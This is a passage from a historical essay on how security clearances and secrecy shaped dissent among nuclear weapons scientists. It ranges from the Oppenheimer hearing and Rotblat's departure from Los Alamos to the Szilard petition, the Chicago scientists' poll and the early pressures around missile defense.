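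The board unanimously found Oppenheimer loyal and praised his discretion with secrets, but it recommended, by two votes to one, against restoring his clearance. The majority cited his disregard for security rules, his susceptibility to influence, his lack of candor as a witness and his conduct over the hydrogen bomb, which it found "sufficiently disturbing" to raise doubts about employing him on similar work. Time's *The Atom* also quotes the majority's concern that his advice had not necessarily served the country's "strongest offensive military interests." The majority thought his lack of enthusiasm had discouraged other scientists from joining the hydrogen bomb project. The dissenter, the chemist Ward Evans, said that failing to clear Oppenheimer would be "a black mark on the escutcheon of our country," according to a newspaper report in New Zealand's Papers Past archive.

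The majority disliked the choice the rules had forced on it. According to Time, the majority would have preferred to recommend that the Commission just stop consulting him, which would have made a ruling on his clearance unnecessary.

On June 29, 1954, the day before Oppenheimer's contract expired, the Commission voted four to one to deny him clearance. The majority cited "fundamental defects in his character" and continuing associations with Communists, and dropped the hydrogen-bomb charges as a reason. Thomas Murray, who voted against Oppenheimer, wrote in the decision (Atomic Energy Commission, 1954) that the government cannot command a citizen's enthusiasm, and that sincere moral opposition to a policy need not make anyone a security risk. The physicist Henry Smyth dissented in *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission* (Smyth, 1954). He called the Chevalier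 lie inexcusable but noted that years of surveillance had produced no evidence that Oppenheimer ever gave away a secret. He found nothing to support the hydrogen-bomb charges and thought the decision set a "dangerous precedent."

The Commission maintained that Oppenheimer had received a fair hearing. He died in 1967, and in December 2022 the secretary of energy, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the Commission's decision because the process had been unfair and had broken the Commission's own rules.

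The Oppenheimer hearing is weaker evidence that people lost their clearances for dissenting than its reputation suggests. All eight members present at the advisory committee's meeting in October 1949 opposed the crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, and none of the other seven lost a clearance over it. Unlike them, Oppenheimer had Communist connections, had lied about Chevalier and had powerful enemies. Dissent seems to have been dangerous mainly to people whose files already contained something an enemy could use. But many physicists who were young in the 1930s had something like that in their past, and few could know how an investigator would see it.

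### Did the hearing silence other scientists?

The Federation reported that a petition supporting Oppenheimer gathered 282 signatures at Los Alamos in one day and eventually 492, more than half the scientific staff. Another 214 scientists at the Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago wrote to the Commission. These scientists worked on secret projects and depended on the agency they were criticizing. But signing became safer once many others had signed, because no director could dismiss half the staff. Protesting was also easier because they were defending a colleague rather than opposing a weapon.

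The council of the American Physical Society, the physicists' professional body, feared a less visible effect. It warned that an adviser who expects officials to use unpopular recommendations against him may give advice that is politically safe instead of technically sound. This prediction is plausible, but neither the council nor the protesting scientists pointed to an adviser who had changed a report.

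Better evidence about self-censorship comes from before the hearing. In 1951 Marie Jahoda and Stuart Cook, social psychologists at New York University, organized long interviews with 70 professional federal employees in Washington and 15 university teachers. They were studying the government's loyalty program, which looked for disloyal employees, and its security program, which looked for people who might let secrets out. In *Security Measures and Freedom of Thought*, Jahoda and Cook (1952) explained that employees could appeal a loyalty decision outside their own agency but not a security decision. In security cases an agency could also suspend people without telling them the specific charges.

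Every interview opened with the same imaginary case. A loyal colleague learns that a neighbor he visits has been accused of being a Communist. He has a reasonably attractive job offer outside government. The interviewers asked whether he should take the offer, go to the security officers, or wait and do nothing. They then added an official letter of inquiry to the case, followed by a formal charge and suspension. They also asked respondents whether they had changed their own habits, and how their colleagues and superiors would behave in such a case.

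Many federal employees had become cautious about politics. One man took an earlier bus to work because passengers on his usual one talked politics. Another person burned old copies of a left-wing magazine. Respondents said employees should avoid subjects such as atomic energy, religion and equal rights for Black Americans. One remembered office arguments a year or two earlier about admitting Communist China to the United Nations, and said he would not believe his ears if a colleague argued for it now.

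Employees feared the investigation as much as the verdict. One woman close to retirement waited more than a year for a hearing and became violently ill before the board cleared her. Others paid for lawyers or lost their colleagues' trust, and an employee who changed departments could face the same charges again. By an official count, full loyalty investigations cleared about 60 employees for each one they did not. Most of the suffering therefore fell on people the boards eventually cleared, so even someone sure of being cleared had reason to avoid attracting attention.

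Respondents' expectations of their superiors seemed to matter most. One said he would advise a colleague in his own department to stay and fight, because he trusted the department's head, but would tell anyone elsewhere to run. Senior employees expected less support than junior ones, apparently because their own superiors worried about Congress.

Two people Jahoda and Cook describe at length show why silence is hard to interpret. Both had become careful about what they read or said. One, a Republican, thought the investigations were good for people. The other was ashamed of his caution and thought that openly disagreeing with a powerful public figure would be suicide for a government employee. He half recommended that an imaginary colleague leave "quickly and quietly" before anyone accused him. The two men may have looked equally discreet to their coworkers, but only the second was complying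 against his convictions.

Jahoda and Cook presented their findings as hypotheses for a larger study. They had chosen people who were willing to talk, not a representative sample, and had no comparable interviews from before the loyalty program. Their respondents were not weapons scientists, and they feared accusations about their friends and politics more than punishment for criticizing a project. They also didn't separate the official programs from Senator Joseph McCarthy's accusations or the blacklists kept by private groups. The interviews make it likely that the atmosphere of 1951 silenced some government employees, but they don't show how much clearance rules contributed.

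Secrecy can also keep people quiet without frightening them. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson studied weapons scientists at the Livermore laboratory in California for his 1996 book *Nuclear Rites*. In a passage that LASG reproduces, he writes that the background investigation and daily secrecy shape a new scientist's identity. They set the staff apart as a privileged and somewhat isolated elite and give them a sense of loyalty to the group. They also subject the staff to a vague surveillance, and some start to monitor themselves. Gusterson adds that the laboratory enforced its rules unevenly and that scientists interpreted them very differently.

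His account suggests that clearance can discourage dissent through loyalty to colleagues as well as fear of punishment. A scientist who can discuss her work only with cleared colleagues has good reason to value their opinion of her. She may keep an objection to herself because she doesn't want to let them down, with no thought of punishment. She may also gradually stop having the objection, so that her silence no longer hides any disagreement.

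### James Doyle and Los Alamos

James Doyle, a political scientist, spent 17 years at Los Alamos working on ways to verify reductions in nuclear weapons. In 2014 the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organization, reported his story, which involved nearly all of these mechanisms. In 2010 he published an article urging Congress to fund research on arms-control technology. He said his division leader then told him that reviewers would in future check articles for "message and political content" as well as for secrets.

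Doyle spent months of his spare time on a longer article, "Why Eliminate Nuclear Weapons?", which called nuclear deterrence a myth. He showed a draft to a senior manager. Doyle said the manager asked him to balance it with arguments in favor of nuclear weapons. Doyle's supervisor at the time, who attended the meeting, agreed that managers wanted him to rethink his approach but said they would not have asked the laboratory to stop publication. The rules did not require a classification review for work done at home, but Doyle submitted the article for one, and the reviewers cleared it.

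The journal *Survival* put the article online on February 1, 2013. Six days later, three trained reviewers told the laboratory's chief classification officer that they found no secrets in it. He overruled them and declared the article classified. Nobody asked *Survival* to withdraw it, so anyone could still read it, but its author, Doyle, could no longer safely mention it. Officials ordered him to bring in his home computer so they could erase his drafts, and told him he would lose a day's pay for each day he refused. They suspended his clearance for a month.

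The laboratory also withdrew Doyle's separate access to intelligence on foreign nuclear programs. His lawyer, Mark Zaid, said that Doyle could have appealed a revocation, but that the laboratory had only stopped sponsoring his access, which left him nothing to challenge. The laboratory dismissed him on July 8, 2014, the day after the Center asked the government about the dispute.

Los Alamos told Doyle that he was losing his job in a program of layoffs. Its officials did not answer the Center's requests for an interview about the case, but Scott Gibbs, a manager who had since retired, said that a weapons program scientist and a House Armed Services Committee staffer had worried that the article contained secrets. As far as he knew, the staffer had not complained about the article's opinions. Gibbs described the decision about Doyle's access to intelligence as routine.

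An internal review in 2013 found that Doyle had followed the rules. But it also found that those who thought the article was classified had acted in good faith, and that there had been no infringement of intellectual freedom. Classification officials at the Energy and State Departments agreed that the article contained secrets. The Energy Department rejected Doyle's whistleblower claim because a debatable classification decision was not a "substantial violation" of law.

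The evidence doesn't settle why Los Alamos dismissed him. The seventeen months between the article and the layoff, and the support of two outside offices for the classification, count against retaliation. The earlier pressure over content, the overruled reviewers and the date of the dismissal suggest it. Colleagues deciding whether to publish something similar may have cared less about the motive than about what they had seen happen to an author who had asked permission. A letter in Committee of Concerned Scientists' *CCS Joins Science Organizations In Protest of DOE Firing Scientist* (2014) quoted a warning from the Federation of American Scientists that such actions would have a chilling effect on independent assessment at the laboratories. One Los Alamos employee defended the article to the Center, but only anonymously. Senior officials responded by urging review of everything employees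 wrote about subjects related to their work, even in their own time.

A laboratory can also punish critics without affecting their clearances. Livermore, which the Atomic Energy Commission funded, took away most of Arthur Tamplin's research staff after he and John Gofman criticized the Commission's radiation limits around 1970.

### Can secrecy protect candor?

Secrecy can also make speaking up easier. In 1949, the Commission's advisers could say in a secret report that the hydrogen bomb was morally wrong without having to defend themselves in the newspapers. People who expect their words to become public may write for the public or say less.

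This protection works only against outsiders, and only as long as officials maintain it. Oppenheimer's superiors had his secret advice on file and used it against him. His hearing board assured each witness that the Commission would not initiate any release of the proceedings. On June 15, 1954, the Commission published the 992-page transcript, four days after one of its members mislaid a copy of hearing material on a train. The Commission said that Oppenheimer's lawyers had already released some of the documents. A scientist deciding whether to testify frankly in a later case would have had reason to doubt such a promise.

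In *Secret Innovation*, Joseph and Poznansky (2024) make a stronger argument for secrecy. They use a formal model to show how secrecy lets researchers test controversial ideas that an open organization would reject. In the model, whoever makes a politically risky decision, such as approving a test or putting a device into use, bears the full consequences if there is trouble, while the other party bears only a fraction of them.

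Suppose that testing an idea does 1 unit of political harm to whoever decides to do it, deploying it does 2, and the other party suffers a quarter as much in each case. The test has a 20 percent chance of showing that the project is worth 6. A manager who approves both steps expects 0.2 × (6 − 2) − 1, or −0.2, so he refuses. A researcher who tests the idea secretly and leaves him to approve deployment expects 0.2 × (6 − 0.5) − 1, or 0.1, so she goes ahead, although she and the manager want exactly the same things. The manager also gains if he doesn't ask what she is doing, since he expects 0.2 × (6 − 2) − 0.25, or 0.55. If he asks, he has to stop her and gets nothing.

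Joseph and Poznansky illustrate the argument with CORONA, the first American reconnaissance satellite, and MKULTRA, the CIA's attempt to control minds with drugs and other methods. Two cases chosen as illustrations can't show how often secrecy helps. The model includes people who want to pursue a project but no one who wants to stop one on moral grounds.

The model suggests which people a secret program would employ. Secret research works in the model only if the manager can trust the researcher's results. The ideal researcher therefore cares little about the moral objections to the research but a great deal about whether the finished product would hurt the country. She would report honestly that a device doesn't work and argue against building it. Managers who hired this way would hear plenty of technical criticism but few moral objections, because few of their staff would have any.

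## Why did almost no one leave the Manhattan Project once Germany was out of the race?

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American wartime program that built the first atomic bombs, because they feared Nazi Germany would build one first. By late 1944 Allied intelligence had learned that Germany had no serious bomb project, and in May 1945 Germany surrendered. Yet almost all of these scientists kept working until the United States bombed Hiroshima on August 6. If secrecy and fear for their careers were keeping people at work against their convictions, we should see signs of it in these months.

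Scientists did not all learn at the same time that Germany was out of the race. The physicist Robert Wilson headed the research division at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs. He recalled in 1982 that he and his colleagues understood how little the Germans had achieved only when the war in Europe ended (*Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History). That left them 90 days to reconsider before Hiroshima. But doubts could have started earlier. The physicist Nina Byers writes in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (2002) that fear of a German bomb had been fading since 1943, and that scientists generally knew Japan lacked the resources to make one.

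General Leslie Groves, the Army officer in charge of the project, did not intend to stop. Byers quotes Groves's record of a conversation with the under secretary of war on March 27, 1945, in which Groves said he had heard no rumors of anyone "flinching" from using the bomb. The two men agreed that the project would still need to go ahead after Germany's defeat ended the race.

### Joseph Rotblat's departure

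Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, began working on the bomb in Liverpool in 1939. He reasoned that if Hitler got one, only the threat of retaliation would stop him from using it. He reached Los Alamos early in 1944 with a British team led by James Chadwick. Rotblat gave his reasons for leaving in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), an essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reproduces much of the essay as *Rotblat Account*.

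In March 1944 Groves came to dinner at the Chadwicks' house, where Rotblat was living, and remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day in the war against Germany, and Rotblat felt this was a betrayal of an ally. He also talked with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who foresaw a nuclear arms race between East and West. The size of the American effort also convinced Rotblat that Germany was unlikely to be ahead.

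In *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, a 1989 conversation with the historian Martin Sherwin held by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Rotblat said that Chadwick gave him the decisive news in October 1944 that intelligence reports indicated the Germans were not working on a bomb. The date surprised Sherwin, because the Allied team investigating German research found direct evidence only later. Rotblat was sure of the date and explained that Chadwick often heard such things before other people did. Most of Rotblat's colleagues therefore did not know about the reports.

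When Rotblat asked to leave, Chadwick warned him that this would cause unpleasantness with the Americans, and took the request to the intelligence chief at Los Alamos, whose approval was needed. The chief showed Chadwick a thick dossier in which agents accused Rotblat of planning to return to England, fly to Soviet-held Poland and parachute in with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had been meeting someone in Santa Fe, for reasons he called altruistic, with Chadwick's permission but against a security rule. But the agents had also reported conversations that never took place, on dates he could easily disprove. The intelligence chief conceded that the dossier was worthless.

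He still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. A New York Review of Books contributor who exchanged e-mails with Rotblat wrote that security officials threatened to arrest him if he told his colleagues. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland, which was partly true. His colleagues gave him a farewell party, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. A box of his research notes and letters disappeared from the train between Washington and New York, and he never got it back. According to Voices of the Manhattan Project's *Joseph Rotblat*, the spying accusation kept him out of the United States until 1964.

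Hirschman worried that when members leave silently, the leadership learns nothing. In this case, the leadership knew exactly why Rotblat was leaving and kept the reason from everyone else. He could not set an example, because his colleagues thought he was going home to look for his wife. The same secrecy kept them from learning about the dossier or the threat of arrest, so his treatment probably deterred few people from following him.

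Leaving was also easier for Rotblat than for many others. He answered to Chadwick rather than to the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, and he could go back to Liverpool. When Sherwin asked what set him apart from colleagues who had heard the same news, Rotblat said any large group will have somebody at one end of the spectrum. He also felt unusually responsible because he had started work on the bomb in Liverpool on his own initiative.

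### Was he the only one?

Edward Condon, a well-known physicist whom Oppenheimer had recruited, resigned from Los Alamos in 1943 after about six weeks, so Digital Commonwealth, an online collection of Massachusetts libraries and archives, is wrong to describe Rotblat as the only scientist ever to quit the Manhattan Project. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Edward Condon* attributes the resignation to clashes with Groves over security. According to the encyclopedia article *Edward Condon*, Groves had objected when Oppenheimer discussed the work with Arthur Compton, the head of the project's Chicago laboratory, and Condon was upset that Oppenheimer did not stand up to Groves. Condon wrote in his resignation letter that the security measures would leave him depressed and ineffective, and that he would be more useful to the war effort at Westinghouse, the engineering company.

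Condon counts as a case of exit because he left over how Groves ran the project, though he did not object to building the bomb. He gave Oppenheimer his reasons, and he had a good job waiting, which in the formal game would make a threat to leave credible. But he used the job to leave rather than to press for changes, and compartmentalization continued.

The museum makes a narrower claim, that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave for moral reasons. This may be true but can't be proved, because if intelligence officers made anyone else give a family reason for leaving, that departure would look ordinary. The New York Review says more carefully that he was the only one "as far as I know." Rotblat's motives were also partly practical, since he thought the work had become pointless as well as wrong. The safest claim is that he is the only scientist known to have left because Germany was out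 of the race.

Mel Watkins's *In Praise of Those Who Would Not Build the Bomb* (2011) names four other scientists who declined to work on the bomb. Max Born, a German refugee at Edinburgh, refused to join the British project and advised his colleague Klaus Fuchs to refuse too. Fuchs joined anyway and later passed the project's secrets to the Soviet Union. Lise Meitner, who had helped to explain nuclear fission, turned down a place with the British group going to America. Franco Rasetti, a former collaborator of the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi, went to Laval University in Quebec. Leon Katz improved naval guns at Westinghouse but would not work on the bomb. Watkins, who admires the four, asked his readers to send more names, so there were probably others.

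All four refused while a German bomb still seemed possible, which suggests stronger objections than Rotblat's. They also gave up less than someone leaving Los Alamos would have, because they had other work and had not yet formed ties to the project or its staff. Since some of the people most opposed to such a weapon had never joined, those inside in 1945 were more likely to accept it.

### Why the others stayed

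Once Rotblat announced his decision to leave, a security ban stopped him from asking his colleagues why they weren't leaving too, so his explanation draws on conversations he had before then and much later. The reason he heard most often was scientific curiosity. People wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others thought the bomb would save many American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and put off their concerns until peacetime. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared that taking a stand would hurt their careers.

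He thought that these three groups were the minority with a social conscience, and that most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide what to do with it.

Of the motives Rotblat described, only fear for one's career involves a penalty for leaving. Curiosity also lowers the payoff from exit in the formal game, because a physicist who quits in June misses the test in July. But nobody imposed that loss on her, and relaxing the secrecy rules or offering her another job would not remove it. A scientist who believed the bomb would shorten the war had no objection to suppress. Those who feared for their careers come closest to quiet compliance, but Rotblat did not name them or say how many there were.

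Other testimony supports him on Japan. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, Rotblat said that reports of Japanese cruelty to prisoners had changed many scientists' minds about using the bomb. A Los Alamos veteran told the San Diego Reader that many of his high school friends had already been killed in the war. He added that everyone at the laboratory knew about the New Mexico National Guard, whose men the Japanese had captured in the Philippines and forced on the Bataan Death March.

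The best evidence from the time that curiosity was a motive is a letter the physicist Edward Teller wrote in July 1945. Leo Szilard, a physicist in Chicago, had asked him to circulate a petition against using the bomb on Japan. In his reply, printed in *Seven Hours of Reminiscences* (Teller, 1983), Teller wrote, "I worked because the problems interested me," and added that he could not claim to have done it simply out of duty. He said he would quit if Szilard convinced him that the moral objections were valid, but he doubted that he would start protesting.

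Even this letter has to be read with caution. Teller knew that the laboratory censored mail, and he sent Oppenheimer a copy with a note saying he hoped Oppenheimer would approve. In 1983 Teller said he had been inclined to sign the petition and regretted letting Oppenheimer talk him out of it, but in the letter he wrote that Szilard's objections had not really convinced him. He may have been hiding his agreement with Szilard from Oppenheimer, or he may have disagreed with Szilard at the time and later wished he hadn't.

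Some scientists seem not to have reconsidered. Byers reports that Richard Feynman, then a young theorist at Los Alamos, told the BBC shortly before his death that in the race against the clock he had forgotten to think about why he joined. Another explanation is that leaving would not have mattered. When the Emerald (1982), a student newspaper in Oregon, asked Paul Olum whether he regretted his work at Los Alamos, he said the answer had to be partly yes, but that the bomb would probably have existed without him and his colleagues. Someone who believes that has less reason to resign, even if another job is easy to find.

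### Robert Wilson's meeting

Wilson asked at the time why the work was continuing. He had been a pacifist before the war, and the cyclotron group he had brought from Princeton had a reputation for complaining. According to the museum's interview, Wilson put up notices sometime between January and April 1945 for a meeting on the impact of "the gadget," as the scientists called the bomb. Oppenheimer warned him that he would get into trouble with Army intelligence. Wilson replied that it was none of their business and invited Oppenheimer to come.

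About 20 people met in a laboratory building to discuss why they were still making a bomb when Germany was almost beaten. Oppenheimer dominated the discussion. A conference to set up the United Nations was due to open in San Francisco on April 25, and he argued that its delegates should not plan the peace without knowing that such a weapon was possible. The scientists also suspected that the military would try to keep the bomb secret after the war unless somebody demonstrated it dramatically. They generally agreed that they should finish the bomb and demonstrate it.

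This argument turned their worry about the bomb into a reason to build it faster. They missed the deadline that came with it. Delegates signed the United Nations Charter on June 26, and the first test took place on July 16. In his account, Wilson does not mention anyone reopening the question between those dates.

He later regretted staying. In *The Day After Trinity*, a documentary preserved by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, he describes the "patriotic fever" that swept him into war work. He says he would like to think that he would have walked away when Germany was defeated, and cannot understand why he didn't, except that leaving was not in the air. After the war, according to Hiroshima & Nagasaki Remembered, he refused any job that required a security clearance.

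Despite this regret, Wilson was not a silent objector in 1945. He raised his doubts openly, against advice and in front of the director, Oppenheimer, who persuaded him. Oppenheimer's authority may have made a weak argument sound strong, but that would be an effect of loyalty, not evidence that Wilson was afraid to speak.

### The protests from Chicago

Scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which had worked out how to produce plutonium for the bomb, protested more. In March 1945 Szilard wrote a memorandum for President Roosevelt about the long-term dangers of atomic weapons, and Albert Einstein wrote a letter asking the president to meet Szilard. Roosevelt died on April 12 with Einstein's letter unopened on his desk. Szilard then met James Byrnes, who would soon become President Truman's secretary of state. Szilard recalled that Byrnes thought having the bomb would make the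 Russians "more manageable."

In June a committee of seven Chicago scientists, including Szilard, set out a longer argument. James Franck, a German refugee and Nobel laureate, chaired the committee. As Byers summarizes it, the Franck Report, dated June 11, warned that a surprise attack on Japan would lose America public support around the world, start an arms race and make it harder to agree on international control of such weapons. The report proposed first showing the bomb's power in an uninhabited place.

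Compton passed the report to the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, with a covering note. Byers thinks he wrote the note to weaken the report's effect. In it, Compton told Stimson that a panel of four scientific advisers, including himself and Oppenheimer, would consider the question within days. He also said the report left out two considerations, though Byers says it mentioned both. On June 16 the panel reported seeing "no acceptable alternative to direct military use." Stimson's committee on atomic policy had already agreed on June 1 that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible.

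Farrington Daniels, a chemist who helped to run the laboratory, then conducted a poll at Compton's request. He asked section chiefs to show some of their staff five possible policies, and each person put the number of the one they preferred in an envelope (Daniels, 1945, *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*). Daniels counted 150 votes.

| Preferred policy | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective in bringing a quick surrender at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
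| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

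People have read these figures in opposite ways. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, added the first two rows and concluded that 61 percent favored using the bomb on Japan in a military setting. Adding the second and third rows instead gives 72 percent who wanted a demonstration and another chance for Japan to surrender. Both readings are possible because a "military demonstration in Japan," the second option, could mean an explosion over an empty bay or an attack on a naval base. Only 13 percent wanted to rule out military use, but 85 percent preferred something other than the first option.

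Szilard was collecting signatures at the same time. His early version, *Leo Szilard’s Petition to the President* (1945), asked Truman not to use atomic bombs at all in the current phase of the war, and 59 people in Chicago signed it. He then rewrote it to win broader support. The final version of July 17, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published the surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities.

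Seventy people signed the petition, including Szilard. Some were senior, such as the physicist Eugene Wigner and an assistant director of the laboratory, but 11 had "junior" in their job titles. Two belonged to the Special Engineer Detachment, a unit of soldiers with technical training. Those two could not resign, so the option of leaving cannot explain why they spoke up.

### What happened to the petition

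In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, Szilard told colleagues at other sites that by signing they risked only the displeasure of some of the people in charge, while the Germans who had kept silent about Nazi crimes would have risked life and liberty by protesting. He thought the petition had little chance of changing anything, but wanted a large number of scientists to go on record. Going on record was an end in itself, which explains why people who expected the petition to fail would still sign.

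Szilard may have underestimated the risk to himself. On the day Szilard wrote the letter, Groves was seeking evidence against him by asking Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's science adviser, what Szilard had said to him in Washington in 1943. Gene Dannen, who published the correspondence in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* (1995), points out that if Szilard had mentioned anything secret, Groves could have charged him under the Espionage Act. Cherwell replied that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness."

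After the war, the Army also drew up lists of the signers, sorting them into "Important" and "Not Important" and often noting when they had left the project. Dannen infers that officials used the lists to retaliate. That is possible, but the lists alone don't show that anyone lost a job for signing, and many scientists left in 1945 and 1946 because the war was over.

In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, Howard Gest, who signed a version of the petition as a young chemist at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, counted about 152 signatures on three petitions in the National Archives. At least 67 of them were on an Oak Ridge version that asked for a demonstration of the bomb before it was used. Gest also quotes the writer Peter Wyden's account, in which Wigner brought the petition to Oak Ridge, the military stopped people from circulating it further, and a colonel "bawled out" Wigner.

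Szilard's colleagues persuaded him, against his judgment, to send the petition through official channels. He gave it to Compton on July 19. Compton sent it to Nichols, who forwarded it to Groves on July 25 with a note saying that the papers "generally support the present plans for use of the weapon." Groves had it delivered to Stimson's office on August 1, while Truman was still at the Potsdam conference, and Stimson's assistant put it in a secret file. A 1946 War Department memorandum stated that the proper authorities had already settled the question and that the scientists had been able to give their opinions through the advisory panel, though the panel had recommended the opposite of what the petitioners wanted.

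Truman apparently never saw the petition, but Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the Navy, who also opposed bombing Japan without warning, got an interview with the president. After the bombings Szilard tried to publish the petition, but Groves wanted it classified as secret again. In a letter to Szilard, an officer guessed that the reason was that readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project. The petition stayed secret until 1958.

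At Los Alamos the petition went to Teller, who took it to Oppenheimer. By Teller's account, Oppenheimer said that scientists had no right to use their prestige to influence political decisions, and that wise leaders in Washington would decide correctly. Teller was mostly relieved that he didn't have to act. He learned years later that Oppenheimer had himself given political advice, as a member of the panel, shortly before their conversation. Some historians say that Oppenheimer banned the petition, but Gest concludes that he only talked Teller out of circulating it.

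The Los Alamos staff may not have been completely silent. Lilli Hornig, a chemist there, signed a petition by Los Alamos scientists asking for a demonstration, according to the introduction to her 2011 interview with the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Gest did not identify one from Los Alamos when counting the surviving petitions, so either it has disappeared or someone misremembered a petition from another site as coming from Los Alamos.

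### Why did scientists in Chicago protest more?

Workload is the most common explanation. The Chicago laboratory had solved its main problems by early 1945, and Teller writes that its scientists had some time to think about moral and political questions. At Los Alamos the pressure was still rising. Wilson recalls in *A Reluctant Division Leader* that the laboratory had to reorganize in August 1944, after its scientists discovered plutonium's high rate of spontaneous fission. He adds that one new division had to develop a different kind of bomb. This rising workload fits Feynman's account well.

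Oak Ridge complicates this explanation, because people doing demanding work for the bomb there still signed the petition. Gest's chemistry group, which was preparing large shipments of radioactive barium for experiments at Los Alamos, strongly supported it. Gest doesn't say how busy the group was in July 1945, so workload may still have mattered.

The Chicago scientists were also further from the weapon. Plutonium chemists could regard their part as finished, while a physicist at Los Alamos had spent two years on an untested device. At least a dozen of the Chicago signers worked in biology or health. Distance could reduce both curiosity about the test and pride in the result. But the Chicago scientists were not necessarily better informed than those at Los Alamos. Wilson visited Chicago about once a month as a courier, knew that people there were discussing a demonstration, and was free to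 talk about it back at Los Alamos. Few of his colleagues acted on what he told them.

Compton and Oppenheimer also differed as leaders, more in how persuasive they were than in how much dissent they allowed. Compton disagreed with his staff, yet he passed on their report and asked for the poll. Chicago was hardly permissive, since the Army ordered younger scientists there to meet only in twos and threes, though they organized seminars anyway. Oppenheimer gave warnings too, but he mostly won people over. Teller wrote that disappointing him "somehow carried with it a sense of wrongdoing." If Oppenheimer's staff had worked under Compton, Wilson's meeting might well have produced a petition.

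The difference in job prospects between Chicago and Los Alamos seems to have mattered least. Scientists in Chicago had to think about what came next because their laboratory's wartime work was nearly done. But many senior people at Los Alamos also expected to return to universities, and after the war nobody knew whether the laboratory would survive. Teller went back to Chicago when Los Alamos's new director could not promise him the weapons program he wanted. What the two groups stood to lose by leaving probably didn't differ enough to explain why scientists in Chicago protested and those at Los Alamos mostly did not.

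The formal game would have predicted roughly the opposite. Early in 1945 Groves badly needed the bomb designers, and many of them could have found work elsewhere, so he might have taken a threat to resign seriously. He needed the Chicago staff much less. Yet the designers made no threat, and it was the Chicago staff who sent him petitions. The simplest explanation is that fewer of the designers objected.

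### How much was quiet compliance?

A scientist could oppose using the bomb on a city and still want to build it. Glenn Seaborg, who co-wrote the Franck Report, later defended the decision to develop the bomb in an interview with the Academy of Achievement, and said that young critics had not lived through the fear of losing the race to Hitler. Someone like him could stay without compromising his beliefs. He objected to how the government planned to use the finished weapon, and he put that objection in writing.

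The Chicago figures give a rough estimate of how many people had misgivings but did not sign the petition. Daniels says that about two-thirds of the academic staff he covered voted, so the staff must have numbered around 225. If the voters were typical, some 190 of the staff preferred one of the four alternatives to immediate, unrestricted use. The final petition had 70 signatures, a little over a third of that number. The other 120 or so were not necessarily complying quietly. The petition asked for published surrender terms instead of a demonstration, and some people may have thought the ballot had already registered their opinion. The two groups also do not match exactly, because at least one signer worked at the nearby Argonne laboratory, which Daniels left out. At most, then, somewhat more than half of those with misgivings in Chicago did not sign, and many of them had still told Compton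 what they thought when he asked.

Nobody held such a ballot at Los Alamos. The surviving evidence from there points mainly to agreement about Japan, absorption in the work, and doubts that people postponed or let Oppenheimer talk them out of. *The early days of Pugwash* in *Physics Today* describes how scientists from the project organized openly after the bombings. Wilson helped to found the association at Los Alamos. Wartime secrecy may have been holding back their objections, but many of the objections may have been new, because by then the test was over, the war had ended, and everyone had seen what the bomb did to two cities.

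Forty years later, Rotblat published a few sentences about colleagues who wanted the project to stop but feared for their careers. Those sentences are the most direct evidence of quiet compliance at Los Alamos. None of those colleagues could have known that he was leaving because of the same objection they kept to themselves.

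## How did dependence on one employer shape dissent over missile defense?

Some of Joseph Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos feared for their careers in 1944, although most had been there for less than two years. By the 1980s a weapons designer might have spent twenty years at one laboratory and had far more to lose.

In March 1983 President Reagan announced a plan to defend the United States against Soviet nuclear missiles, partly with weapons in space. It became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars." Scientists argued about it inside the weapons laboratories and at universities, so we can compare those who depended on a laboratory for their jobs with those who did not.

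### Ties to one laboratory

A physicist who has spent two decades predicting how a warhead will behave has few possible employers. In the United States, only Livermore and Los Alamos designed the nuclear parts of warheads. Moving to a university is difficult because hiring committees judge candidates by their publications, and a designer's best work may be in classified reports the committee can't read. The colleagues who could vouch for that work aren't allowed to describe it.

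Location also affected how much scientists depended on their laboratory. In Los Alamos, an isolated town built around the laboratory, changing jobs usually meant selling the house and moving the family. Staff at Livermore had more choice of employers because San Francisco was close by.

A pension can keep people in a job even when another employer offers the same salary. Suppose a plan pays 2 percent of final salary for each year of service. A physicist who joined at 25 earns $50,000 at 45 and will earn $100,000 at 60, wherever she works. If she stays until 60, she gets a pension of $70,000 a year. If she moves at 45 to an employer with an identical plan, she gets $20,000 a year from the old plan and $30,000 from the new one. Moving costs her $20,000 a year in retirement.

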